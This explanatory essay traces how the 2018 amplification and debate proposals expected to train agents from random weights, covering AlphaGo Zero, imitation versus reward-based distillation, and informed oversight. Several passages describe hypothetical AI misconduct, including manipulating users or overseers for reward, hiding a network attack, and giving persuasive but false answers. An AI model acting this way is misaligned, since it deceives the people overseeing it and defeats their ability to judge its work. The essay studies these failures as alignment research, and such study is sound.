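# How the 2018 amplification and debate proposals expected to train their agents, before pretrained language models

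## What amplification and debate were for, and what machine learning could do in 2018

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly. To train an AI system, somebody has to be able to tell it whether it did well, and on some important tasks nobody can. Researchers at OpenAI published both methods in 2018. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents argue in front of a human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a person break a hard question into easier ones and hand those to copies of the AI.

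The agents in both papers start as neural networks with random weights, so everything they can do has to come from training. A researcher today would normally start from a large language model that already writes fluent English. Parts of the 2018 training plans look strange now because they were not designed around such a model.

### Where a training signal comes from

A training signal is the information a learner gets about how well it did, in the form of a label, a demonstration or a reward. Machine-learning theory is mostly about how to learn from a given signal. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that in practice the signal has to come from somewhere. A wrong signal can produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

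The standard training methods differ mainly in the signal they use. In supervised learning, the learner gets example inputs paired with the right outputs, such as photographs labelled with what they show, and adjusts itself until its own outputs match. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a numerical reward instead of a right answer to copy, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Imitation learning trains a model to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation, and is often supervised learning with the demonstrator's action as the label. Self-play trains an agent by having it compete against copies of itself, so that its opponent improves as fast as it does.

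Pretraining means training a model to predict large amounts of general text before adapting it to a task. GPT and BERT, two early pretrained models, came out in 2018, but neither proposal builds on them.

Christiano and his co-authors sort tasks by where the signal could come from. They give one example for each combination of source and method:

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
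|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

An algorithmic signal is one that a program can compute. A short program can score a game of Go or check that a list of numbers is sorted, and it can do so millions of times with little computing power.

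Most useful tasks have no such program. There is no formula for driving well, so a person has to provide the signal, either by doing the task or by judging someone else's attempt. Irving and colleagues rank tasks that people can only judge as harder than tasks they can demonstrate. For example, a person can show a robot gripper how to pick up a block, but can't work a robot's joints through a backflip, even though they can recognise a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already shown in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that judging could be enough in simple settings. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and from those comparisons agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement without access to the real reward function.

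Other tasks are beyond human scale, meaning that a person can neither do them nor reliably judge the result. Suppose a city wants to know which of two public transit designs is better. One could train an AI to imitate human opinions about transit designs, but those opinions may be far from the best available. One could instead train it to predict how transit systems turn out, but each new data point takes about ten years to arrive. Christiano and colleagues also counted economic policy and the security of large computer networks as tasks beyond human scale, and they knew of no general method for such tasks.

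When a task has no training signal, people tend to pick something measurable that correlates with what they want and train on that. For example, a company that cannot measure whether its product is good for society in the long run might reward an AI for user-reported satisfaction. A strong enough learner may then find that deceiving or manipulating users is an effective way to get high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's Law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The proposals therefore treated the missing signal as a safety problem as well as an obstacle to learning the task.

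### The two proposals

In iterated amplification, a human expert, H, trains an agent, X. H splits a hard question into subquestions, has copies of X answer them, and combines the answers. X then learns to produce the group's answer in one step, without help. This makes X a little better, so the next group H assembles is better too, and the cycle repeats. *Capability amplification*, a post that Paul Christiano wrote in 2016, gives a small example in which a person asks an AI whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the AI answers that it doesn't know. The person then breaks the question into parts, asking how one measures solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). From the AI's answers, the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. The method assumes that a person coordinating several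 copies of X can do better than one copy by itself. The improvement can be slight, because X can learn from even a slightly better answer.

In debate, two agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other's case. Irving and his co-authors use the example of where to go on holiday. One agent names Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to know beforehand that passports mattered. The proposal's central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and a judge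 can supervise agents that know far more than the judge does. If it is false for some class of questions, training rewards persuasive answers, whether or not they are true. Irving and his co-authors say that whether the claim holds is an empirical question.

### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

Neither proposal came from nowhere. Both lean on a method that had just produced the most impressive result in machine learning, a Go program that taught itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which *Nature* published on 19 October 2017, described AlphaGo Zero, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by learning to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and the rules of the game. Its training goes round a loop:

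1. A neural network takes in the board position and its recent history. It puts out a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v.
2. A tree search explores the game from that position, using p to decide which lines deserve attention and v to evaluate the positions it reaches. After 1,600 simulations, or about 0.4 seconds, it produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p did.
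3. The program plays a move according to π, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π, and v closer to z. The improved network goes back to step 1 and makes the next search stronger.

Training in step 4 minimises l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖², in which no term refers to a human player. The first term penalises wrong guesses about the winner, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third discourages large weights θ so that the network does not memorise its games.

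After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017) extended the approach to chess and shogi with a program called AlphaZero.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) had arrived at the same idea some months earlier in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and named it expert iteration. They call the slow search the expert and the fast network the apprentice. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, and the expert uses the apprentice to improve its search, which gives the apprentice better moves to imitate. The method combines the two because a search can find a strong move in one position but learns nothing that carries over to another, as *Policy Gradient Search*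 (2019) explains, while a network generalises well.

They measured one turn of the cycle in experiments with the board game Hex. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search until the two were about equally strong, with the network winning 87 of 162 games. They then used the network to guide the search, and the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original.

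In AlphaGo Zero, the network alone never became as strong as the network with search. Silver and colleagues also trained a larger version for 40 days and rated it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network scored 3,055 when it picked the move it rated most likely, and 5,185 when it used search. So even a fully trained network could still learn from the much stronger play it produced with search.

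For the Go paper, the DeepMind team also trained a second network, with the same architecture, to predict strong human players' moves. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting them and improved faster at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The team argued more generally that learning from human experts may limit performance. This probably helps explain why people designing training schemes a few months later were comfortable starting from random weights.

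### What Go has and a transit system lacks

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, posted on the day the *Nature* paper came out, treats AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for his own scheme. The network corresponds to the agent X, and the tree search corresponds to the person working with many copies of X. In each case, a fast policy learns to approximate a slower process built out of that same policy. Irving took inspiration for debate from amplification and AlphaGo, as discussed in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*.

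Debate closely parallels Go. If AlphaZero shows a novice its move, the novice cannot tell whether the move is good. But the novice can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then for the best reply to that, and so on until the game ends, and then count the score. "AI Safety via Debate" describes AlphaZero as the debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge.

The analogy is weakest at that replacement. The rules of Go determine who wins, but the tasks that amplification and debate were meant for have no equivalent rules. In debate, a person's verdict replaces the score, and unlike the rules of Go, a person can pick the wrong winner. Amplification has no contest. Christiano and his co-authors call their method very similar to expert iteration and say the key difference is that it lacks an external objective. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits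 questions and combines answers, and X has to learn that standard while it is still becoming competent.

In the comments under his post on AlphaGo Zero, Christiano accepted that the program is "better-grounded" than amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for running experiments. The same discussion includes the explanation that even two players making random moves finish a game of Go with a winner, so there is a result to learn from on the first day. Two copies of an untrained question-answering system would only exchange random symbols, which produces no such result.

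### From 2016 to 2018

The ideas developed over about two years. In *Capability amplification*, dated 2 October 2016, Christiano thought the problem better suited to philosophers than to machine-learning researchers. A year later, after AlphaGo Zero, he called a closely related version tractable and said it could be studied with existing machine learning. By early March 2018, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy had written an accessible summary of his scheme, which habryka (2018) shared on the forum LessWrong as *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*. OpenAI announced the debate paper on 3 May 2018 in a post also titled *AI safety via debate*. The amplification paper followed in October, with an accompanying post on the 22nd.

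The 2016 post gives a simple theoretical account in which amplified ability comes from the human. The process starts with an agent that does nothing. Amplifying it once produces a system that can do whatever the person can do unaided. Amplifying again gives the person helpers, each as good as the person was alone. However many times this is repeated, the whole structure reduces to copies of the same person consulting one another, and the number of copies grows exponentially.

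But nobody can hire that many copies of a person, so a neural network has to stand in for them. In the salt and sugar example, the helper understood English, knew what solubility means, and had two figures from chemistry. A network with random weights has none of this. In Go, such a network could learn what it needed from the rules and a few million games of self-play. That training doesn't teach English, though, and Irving and colleagues acknowledged that dialogue models in 2018 were still far from human performance. This leaves the question of where the agents' abilities were supposed to come from.

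## The first agent: learning from human demonstrations

In Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, the first agent learns by copying a person. She calls this agent A[0] and its successors A[1], A[2] and so on. Her example is a personal assistant. H, a person who knows the job, trains A[0] to do it the way H would. A[0] learns to understand English instructions, write emails and put together a meeting schedule.

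Cotra acknowledges that this assumes a much more powerful kind of imitation learning than the systems of the time were capable of, one that gives A[0] nearly human-level abilities. A[0] has to do H's work about as well as H does, but it doesn't have to be indistinguishable from H.

A[0] can't do anything that H can't, but it runs much faster than a person, and H can run many copies at once. H might ask one copy to find the best time for a client's recurring team meeting, another to work out what the client should have for lunch, and another to balance the client's budget. Each copy quickly returns roughly what H would have produced more slowly, and H combines the results. Cotra compares H to a chief executive, who gets far more done in a day by delegating to a large team than by working alone. A[1] then learns from the team of H and the copies instead of from H alone.

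The example works because A[0] is already good at the job. If it were a poor assistant, H would have to check its budgets line by line, and using a hundred more copies would add to that work.

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that imitating people was already a dominant way of training AI systems, although researchers didn't usually describe it that way. Object-recognition systems copy the people who label photographs, translation systems copy human translators, and transcription systems copy human transcribers. The main exceptions he saw were reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, which he thought figured prominently in the thinking of people who worry about controlling AI. He expected that imitation might stop working as systems improved, rather than become dangerous, and that engineers would then replace or supplement it.

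But those systems each copy one kind of output, such as the name a labeller gives a picture. Cotra's A[0] had to copy a personal assistant, who reads a vague request, works out what the client meant, and does several different things about it.

### Narrow and broad methods

Cotra places imitation and four other training methods on a spectrum from narrow methods, which keep the learner close to what a person would do or approve of at each step, to broad ones, which let it choose how to reach a long-term goal. Two of the five use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain a person's behaviour.

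| Method | What the learner takes in | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning (narrow) | Examples of the expert doing the task | Act as the expert would |
| Narrow inverse reinforcement learning | The expert's actions, on the presumption that they are roughly the right ones | Infer the expert's near-term goals and pursue them |
| Narrow reinforcement learning | Frequent ratings of how reasonable its choices are | Make choices that people rate as reasonable |
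| Broad reinforcement learning | Occasional rewards for how satisfied people are with the eventual consequences | Maximise the total reward it expects in future |
| Broad inverse reinforcement learning | The expert's actions, perhaps with a detailed model of human psychology and irrationality | Infer people's deep long-term values and pursue them |

The broad methods are attractive because the learner can discover strategies no person has thought of. If somebody could write down exactly what makes a good personal assistant, a strong learner maximising that description would become far better than any human assistant. Nobody can, so the learner has to maximise a substitute, and Goodhart's Law applies again. Cotra warns that the behaviour that scores best on even an almost correct substitute could be disastrous.

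Inferring the goal from people's behaviour doesn't obviously help, because deep values are so hard to infer. Christiano describes the problem in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an article on the website Arbital. An AI that had learned a person's long-term values could keep pursuing that person's goals after they died. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. But it would have to settle questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how much weight to give other people's welfare against one's own. Christiano thought it unclear how anyone would solve this even with unlimited computing power. A narrow value learner has a much easier job, such as inferring that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone.

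Narrow methods are safer because they restrict the agent to the range of known human behaviour. If an assistant acts as H would, it has H's faults, but people have experience with those. Cotra says this reduces the risk significantly but does not claim that it removes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic, expected a network trained on human-labelled data to match human thinking only roughly, with odd flaws that would show up on unusual inputs.

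One way to train an imitator is to have it fool a classifier, a model whose job is to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* has Christiano's account of a 2004 method of this kind by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng:

1. The classifier compares the expert's behaviour with every strategy the learner has found so far, and looks for a rule that separates them.
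2. The learner uses reinforcement learning to search for a new strategy that the rule classes as the expert's.
3. The classifier adds this strategy to its collection and looks for a new rule. The two carry on until no rule works.

The classifier has to keep training against the learner's old strategies, because if it trained only against the latest one, the two could cycle through the same strategies repeatedly. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier's rule a reward function, but it rewards the learner only for resembling the expert. The learner will therefore never do better than the expert, and it will copy every quirk of the expert that the linear classifier can measure.

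The other narrow methods also have difficulties. Christiano pointed out that in inverse reinforcement learning, a person who always does the job well gives the learner no evidence about which imperfections matter most. For example, if H always books the right room at the right time, the learner can't infer whether to give up the room or the time when it can't get both.

Readers of Cotra's summary argued in the comments about a more basic problem with narrow reinforcement learning. One asked whether an agent rewarded for reasonable choices would try to create situations where some choice looks especially reasonable, like a villain who creates a public threat to be seen defeating it. Someone suggested in reply rewarding each step by how much it improves the situation. If V(s) is a person's intuitive rating of a situation s, the reward for going from s₀ to s₁ is V(s₁) − V(s₀). The agent then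 loses as much reward by creating a threat as it gains by defeating it.

But when the agent adds up these rewards over a whole sequence of steps, the intermediate ratings cancel and leave V(final situation) − V(starting situation), so the agent is again trying to reach whatever final situation a person would rate highest. Another commenter objected that narrow reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid this. The reply was that pursuing outcomes is fine over short periods, as long as people don't use consequences to judge actions they can't understand. How narrow the method is therefore depends on how long the agent adds up its rewards. Cotra similarly says that the trade-off between ability and safety exists within each method as well as between methods.

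An agent that stays narrow does not get better than people, and many researchers concerned with AI safety had lost interest in imitation for this reason. Christiano thought they were too quick, because an expert who uses AI systems while giving the demonstrations can make them far better than anything the expert could do alone. In the article on ambitious and narrow goals, he makes a related case for narrow value learning, arguing that if people can make very sophisticated plans with the help of AI assistants, it may be enough for each assistant to help with short-term goals. In amplification, A[0] is the first of these assistants.

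### ALBA and the weak first agent

In 2016, before Cotra's summary, Christiano had published a version of the same plan under the name ALBA. Readers took the two texts to describe one approach, for example in a March 2018 summary that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted on its blog that May (MIRI, 2018).

Christiano (2017) describes a less able first agent in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January of that year. An expert trains a weak reinforcement-learning agent using imitation learning, expert feedback or inverse reinforcement learning. The agent and the expert then work together, and think for longer, to find better decisions, and the cycle repeats. The training options are close to Cotra's narrow methods, but Christiano does not require the agent to do the expert's job nearly as well as the expert.

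He also listed requirements he did not yet know how to meet. The expert has to be able to train a weaker agent. The learning has to be robust and semi-supervised, meaning that the agent learns mostly from unlabelled cases. Given extra time, the human and the agent together have to do better than the agent alone, without picking up goals that the human doesn't share.

Two months later, in March 2017, Christiano explained how weak the agent could be. Its abilities should be roughly the overlap between what the overseer can do and what the learning algorithm can learn. A poor algorithm makes the overlap smaller and the agent less useful, but the procedure can still start. On this account, A[0] is as good as the technology of the day allows.

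Christiano also wrote the proposal as a computer program. In *alba*, he calls the system theoretical and explains that he ran the code with mocked-up AI capabilities to be precise about how the scheme would work. The main function takes a human and is supposed to return an agent that is aligned with the human but much smarter. It can't do so until somebody replaces one of the mock-ups with a real algorithm that combines imitation with reinforcement learning.

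Another version of the program does run. Its learner memorises what the human does and asks the human whenever it meets a new situation. Christiano said that this version works, but added "good luck getting it to do anything". The user has to type in every new step, because memorising one answer doesn't help with the next question. The program already had the parts that pass questions around and combine answers, but it lacked a learner that could generalise from a person's examples. Christiano warned that even with such a learner, the code had deal-breaking problems and would not produce an aligned system if someone used it with powerful AI.

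### Starting near human level or starting from random weights

Cotra's summary contains another beginning besides the near-human A[0]. It is in her pseudocode, which is very short:

    A ← random initialization
    repeat: A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

Here the first agent is a network with random weights, so it has no skill as a personal assistant. As in Christiano's 2016 account, amplifying a useless agent just gives H working alone. Distilling H's work then produces an agent that imitates H, which is the A[0] of Cotra's prose. In theory, then, the random start leads to the near-human start after one round of amplification and distillation.

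A commenter on the summary counted the rounds for a simple case in which A[0] is a rock and each team consists of one person and two copies of the current agent. A[1] then imitates one person, A[2] imitates a person with two such helpers, or three people in total, and A[3] imitates seven. In general, A[n] imitates 2ⁿ − 1 people. If A[0] already imitates one person, this saves one round, and the formula becomes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

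However, most of the difficulty is in that round. The count assumes that each round completes distillation, so a single round has to train a competent assistant from random weights.

Christiano and colleagues avoid this assumption in the amplification paper of October 2018. Their agent, X, also starts at random, but it begins helping H before it has mastered H's work. At first H asks X subquestions and gets mostly nonsense back. But H can answer some questions without help, and X eventually learns to copy those simple answers. H can then use X's simple answers to deal with slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer too. Throughout training, H and X together perform only modestly better than X alone, and X keeps learning to match their combined performance.

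Christiano had considered a similar choice in March 2017. One version of his scheme used a chain of separate agents, each training the next, and was easier to analyse. The other used a single agent that kept learning while it helped the human decide how to reward it. He thought the single agent was more practical, partly because training N separate agents could take N times as long. But he worried that it might manipulate the human into rewarding manipulation, and that nothing in the loop would correct this. He suggested that the human sometimes decide without the agent's help, or use an older version of it.

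OpenAI's post about the October paper describes something in between. People first demonstrate very small tasks, such as deciding whether one line in a computer's log file looks suspicious, and the AI learns them. People then split slightly larger tasks into pieces the AI can handle, and it learns the larger tasks from the results. This begins with human demonstrations, as Cotra's A[0] does, but nobody has to demonstrate the whole job of defending a network. The post describes people doing this work, but OpenAI had not yet used human participants, though it said it intended to.

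### What each start needs from the learner and from H

The near-human start needs a learner that can learn a whole job from one person's demonstrations or ratings, before any copies exist to help. The random start needs much less at first, since X only has to learn the easiest questions. Later it needs more, because X has to keep learning while its target changes, and there must always be questions slightly too hard for X alone that H can answer with X's help. The designer also has to choose training questions broad enough to include every subquestion H will ask, or X won't practice the ones left out.

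The October experiments had easy questions to start with. The inputs were short strings built from a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols, and H was a hand-written program that could split every question. A personal assistant has no questions that easy. Even "When is my next meeting?" is in English, so X would still have to learn the language if training started with the easiest questions.

The two starts also use H's time differently. A near-human A[0] needs H to demonstrate or rate the full range of the work before H gets any help in return. With the random start, H reads a lot of nonsense at first and has to stay involved throughout, because X's answers keep changing and someone has to demonstrate how to use the new ones. Cotra left open how much time and computing power the training would take.

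Christiano had suggested a budget in 2017. He said he would be happy if his scheme made training about 20% more expensive than ordinary reinforcement learning, and gave an example of how the sum might work:

10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%

The first 10% of the budget goes to learning the reward and making the agent robust. The rest goes to the overseer, which in this example takes a thousand times as many resources to run as the agent, so training can use it only once for every 10,000 times the agent acts. The agent therefore has to learn a great deal from very few human judgments.

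The October paper has the only measurements, and they come from toy problems. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples to learn the tasks. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H per task, because H only had to show how to split questions and combine answers. At one minute of a person's time per example or call, ten million examples would take about 80 years of full-time work, and 24,000 calls would take ten weeks.

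Those ten weeks are for a puzzle about permutations or graphs, which is simpler than an assistant's job. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more from H, and noted that just learning to predict what H would do might require a high-quality language model.

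## Distillation: copying the amplified system or being rewarded by it

Amplification gets better answers by doing more work. If H asks ten copies of X for help with a question, the answer takes ten runs of X plus H's own time. If each helper were instead a person with ten copies of X, one answer would take a hundred runs and eleven people, and a further level would take a thousand runs. Distillation stops this growth by training X to give in one step roughly the answer the group would give. The next group can then use the improved X as a helper, with only one run needed for each helper's answer.

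X learns the group's results but not the steps behind them. Christiano and colleagues point out that X may solve a problem in a totally different way from H. They think this flexibility is important, because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. The drawback is that nobody can check X's reasoning by looking at how H split the question.

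### Three ways to train the fast agent

The October 2018 paper mentions three ways in which X could learn from the group:

| Method | Input | Training target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised prediction | Questions paired with the group's answers | The group's answer, one symbol at a time | A model that predicts what the group would answer |
| Imitation of actions | Records of what the group did in each situation | Behaviour that matches the group's | An agent that acts as the group would |
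| Reinforcement learning | Questions and X's own attempts at them | A high score from the group | An agent whose attempts the group rates highly |

Suppose a client wants a meeting next week. With supervised prediction, the group settles on Tuesday at ten, and training makes X more likely to write "Tuesday at ten" in response to that request. With imitation of actions, the group opens the calendars, emails the participants and books a room, and X learns to take the same actions in the same circumstances. With reinforcement learning, X suggests a time, such as Wednesday at nine. H has one copy of X check the calendars and another check travel times, then scores the suggestion six out of ten. Training makes X more likely to suggest Wednesday at nine if six is above its usual score, and less likely if six is below it.

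Researchers sometimes drew the line between the methods in different places. Christiano counted ordinary supervised learning as imitation, but by "imitation learning" he normally meant training against a classifier, or inferring the demonstrator's goals and then using reinforcement learning to pursue them. So a scheme can use a reinforcement-learning algorithm and still be imitation. The more useful distinction is whether the group shows X what to do or scores what X has done.

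This difference appears in the mathematics. Let p(a|q) be the probability that X gives answer a to question q. Supervised prediction takes the group's answer, a\*, and changes X's weights in the direction

∇ log p(a\*|q),

which makes a\* more likely. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, gives the corresponding rule for reinforcement learning. X produces an answer a of its own, the group returns a score R(q, a), and the weights change in the direction

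R(q, a) · ∇ log p(a|q).

The higher an answer's score, the more likely X becomes to give it again. In practice, one subtracts X's expected score from the actual score, so answers that score worse than usual become less likely.

In the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah wondered why question answering would need reinforcement learning, since each answer gets just one score. Christiano replied that X still has to produce the answer one word at a time. Shah restated this as treating each added word as an action, where every action gets zero reward except the one that ends the answer.

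A network with random weights can learn much more easily from the first rule than from the second. Supervised prediction gives X a good answer to learn from, however bad its own answers are, while a score only provides information about answers X has already tried. If answers are ten symbols long and the vocabulary has 30 symbols, a network choosing at random would produce a particular answer about once in 590 trillion attempts. Christiano used the example of an agent learning to write emails, where almost every string of characters is nonsense and so equally terrible. He suggested giving such an agent demonstrations or partial credit as hints, and shifting towards the real reward as it improves.

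William_S similarly expected imitation to learn faster when human data gave the model a good start, because imitation would not require exploration. He thought reinforcement learning could be faster when that start was poor or the demonstrations were hard to reproduce, and he favoured combining the two. Christiano expected to start from a model trained to predict the next symbol in any case. So even if X eventually learned from rewards, it would probably need some other training first.

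### The reward route in 2018

The experiments in the October paper used supervised prediction. But Christiano and his co-authors suspected that in many important applications they would instead learn a reward function from the group, then train X to maximise it.

Christiano later confirmed that he usually described reinforcement learning as the intended form of distillation, except perhaps when comparing his scheme with AlphaGo Zero, where the network copies the search. His series of posts *Iterated Amplification* presents the scheme as a general outline that can use different algorithms for amplification and for learning a reward, although the AlphaGo Zero comparison makes it easy to assume that X will always copy the group.

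Other researchers were also working on learned rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the problem into learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training an agent to maximise it. In the recursive version, agents trained in earlier rounds help the user evaluate the next agent. Christiano thought this version fitted within iterated amplification, although he understood that its designers had arrived at it mostly independently.

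The group can also compare answers instead of scoring them. Christiano's example is estimating how much a cup of coffee improves Alice's life. It is easier to ask directly which choice is better than to estimate how happy she will be in a year with and without the coffee and subtract, because the errors in the two estimates would be far larger than the effect of the coffee. If C(a, a′) is how much better answer a is than answer a′, then C(a′, a) is the same number with the opposite sign. Two agents can each propose an answer and receive these numbers as their rewards, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

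### A robot that learns to fail

Christiano wanted to use rewards even though the group can already demonstrate good answers and imitation, as a narrow method, seems safer. *Against mimicry* considers an AI that predicts what its user would do and does it. This is appealing because the AI never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it would make an elaborate plan to take over the world only if its user would. Christiano thought this approach was more sensible than it first appears, but seriously flawed, because most realistic systems can't copy a person exactly in any rich domain. They have to settle for the closest behavior they can manage, which may be useless.

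His example is a robot learning to stack blocks from a person. The person stacks them successfully 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock them over in almost exactly the way the person does. If the robot fails with frequency f, the probabilities are:

| Outcome | Person | Robot |
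|---|---|---|
| Stacks the blocks in 3 seconds | 0.95 | 0 |
| Stacks the blocks in 10 seconds | 0 | 1 − f |
| Knocks the pile over | 0.05 | f |

One way to measure imitation is to ask how often the robot and the person would do the same thing. They can only match by both failing, so the chance of a match is

(0.95 × 0) + (0 × (1 − f)) + (0.05 × f) = 0.05f.

This is highest when f = 1. The best imitator by this measure knocks the pile over every time.

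Another common measure is the KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution is from another. If Q is the robot's distribution and P is the person's, the divergence from robot to person is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln (Q(x) / P(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. If f is any smaller, the robot sometimes stacks the blocks in 10 seconds, which the person never does. That term has a zero in the denominator, so the divergence is infinite. The robot again does best by always failing.

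The example doesn't depend on the divergence being infinite. If the person stacks the blocks slowly once in 10,000 tries, every value of f gives a finite divergence. The divergence is lowest at about f = 0.998, so the robot should still fail about 99.8% of the time.

The result depends on the direction of the divergence. D(P‖Q), from person to robot, averages over what the person does rather than what the robot does. The person usually stacks the blocks in 3 seconds, which the robot can never do, so D(P‖Q) is infinite whatever the value of f, and minimising it doesn't favour any value. Supervised prediction minimises the divergence in this direction. If the robot could manage a quick stack once in a thousand tries, the divergence would be finite, but it would be lowest if the robot failed on all its other tries. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) discusses a constraint that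 uses the other direction, from the agent being trained to a more familiar "base policy". That direction heavily penalises an agent for doing things the base policy would almost never do.

Training against a classifier that learns to tell the robot from the person doesn't help either. Suppose the classifier gets equal numbers of clips of each. Only the robot stacks slowly, but the person sometimes fails too, so the robot is more likely to pass for the person by failing than by stacking slowly.

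The person wants a slow, successful stack, which is easy to express with a reward. If a successful stack earns 1 and a failure earns 0, a robot that fails with probability f has an expected reward of 1 − f, which is highest when it never fails.

### Can imitation be repaired?

*Against mimicry* partly addresses the objection that the example is unfair because the robot is physically slower. It suggests letting the person operate the robot by remote control, so that they share the robot's limitations and demonstrate slow stacks. But when a commenter raised the point, the reply was that a robot can be physically able to do something and still fail to learn it. The network might be too small, there might be too little training data, or training might get stuck in a poor solution.

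The same commenter suggested the Wasserstein metric, which accounts for how far apart two outcomes are. A 10-second stack could then count as nearly the same as a 3-second stack, and a collapsed pile as very different. This works for blocks, but written answers would need a measure of how close two answers are, and there may not be a good one.

Another option is for the demonstrator to adapt to the learner. Christiano's Arbital article on mimicry uses the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the agent can't learn to. A classifier may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. An agent trained to satisfy that rule chases stars it can't collect and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by playing differently. Christiano proposed that the human inspect the rule, stop collecting stars and try to score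 well without them. The classifier then trains on the new demonstrations, and this repeats until it can no longer distinguish the agent from the human. He called this meeting halfway, and suspected that researchers already do something similar when they choose tasks their systems can manage.

Meeting halfway gets harder as the demonstrator becomes more capable. Christiano said that *Against mimicry* was mostly about imitating an amplified agent rather than one person. Each round of amplification makes that agent more capable, but the network that copies it stays the same size. Eventually the agent will do things the network can't reproduce, even if the network could have imitated one person very well. One participant in a later discussion suggested that the agent could act like a teacher, trying harder material and backing off when the network stopped learning. That might work, but the agent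 would need to know which of its abilities the network could learn.

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano concludes that falling back on maximisation is sensible, and that it was the only response anyone really understood at the time. The agent could infer the person's goals and pursue them, or maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He still thought direct imitation was worth trying to fix, because maximisation has its own problems.

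Christiano also wanted aligned systems to perform about as well as systems trained without regard to alignment. If reinforcement learning turned out to be much more effective than supervised learning, he did not see how a scheme without it could keep up. This puzzled one commenter, because the amplified group could already demonstrate the performance X was supposed to reach. People usually choose reinforcement learning when they lack a demonstrator, when judging is easier than demonstrating, or when they want to surpass the demonstrator. One answer, given in *Against mimicry*, is that a demonstration doesn't help much if X can't follow it. But the size of reinforcement learning's advantage depends on how far X falls short of the group, and nobody had measured that.

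### What the group has to know

Rewards work only if the group can tell whether X has done well. This is hard because X may know things the group doesn't. In Christiano's early example, an AI that paints may copy a work the judge has never seen. If the judge can't tell, the AI can earn just as high a reward by copying as by painting something original.

He called the problem informed oversight. The overseer, here the group, must be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. Taylor and co-authors at MIRI (2016) included it among eight research topics and described it as training a system to take actions that help an overseer assess its performance accurately. Another of the eight was imitating people doing complex, difficult tasks.

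In a later example with higher stakes, Christiano describes an AI that defends a computer network and whose overseer rewards it when there seem to have been no attacks. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network and still not know which ones are harmful. An AI that hides an attack can therefore get the same reward as one that prevents it.

An agent rewarded only for actions the group understands would be less useful than its competitors, because some actions reliably work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Asking X to explain itself would reward X for convincing the group, and Christiano saw no particular reason to think that convincing explanations would be honest.

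Christiano mainly hoped that the group would be smarter than X and could look at how X reached its decision. In the painting example, if the AI consults stored pictures while it works, the judge can check which ones it used, but there is no such list if the AI has memorised the pictures in its weights. X may also have learned many regularities during training that nobody in the group has ever stated, and he thought it very unclear how to guarantee that the group would know them too.

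Supervised prediction needs less of this, because the group supplies the answer instead of judging one that X invented. Christiano thought the overseer would still need to understand what the network had learned, in order to be confident that the network would behave well on unusual inputs.

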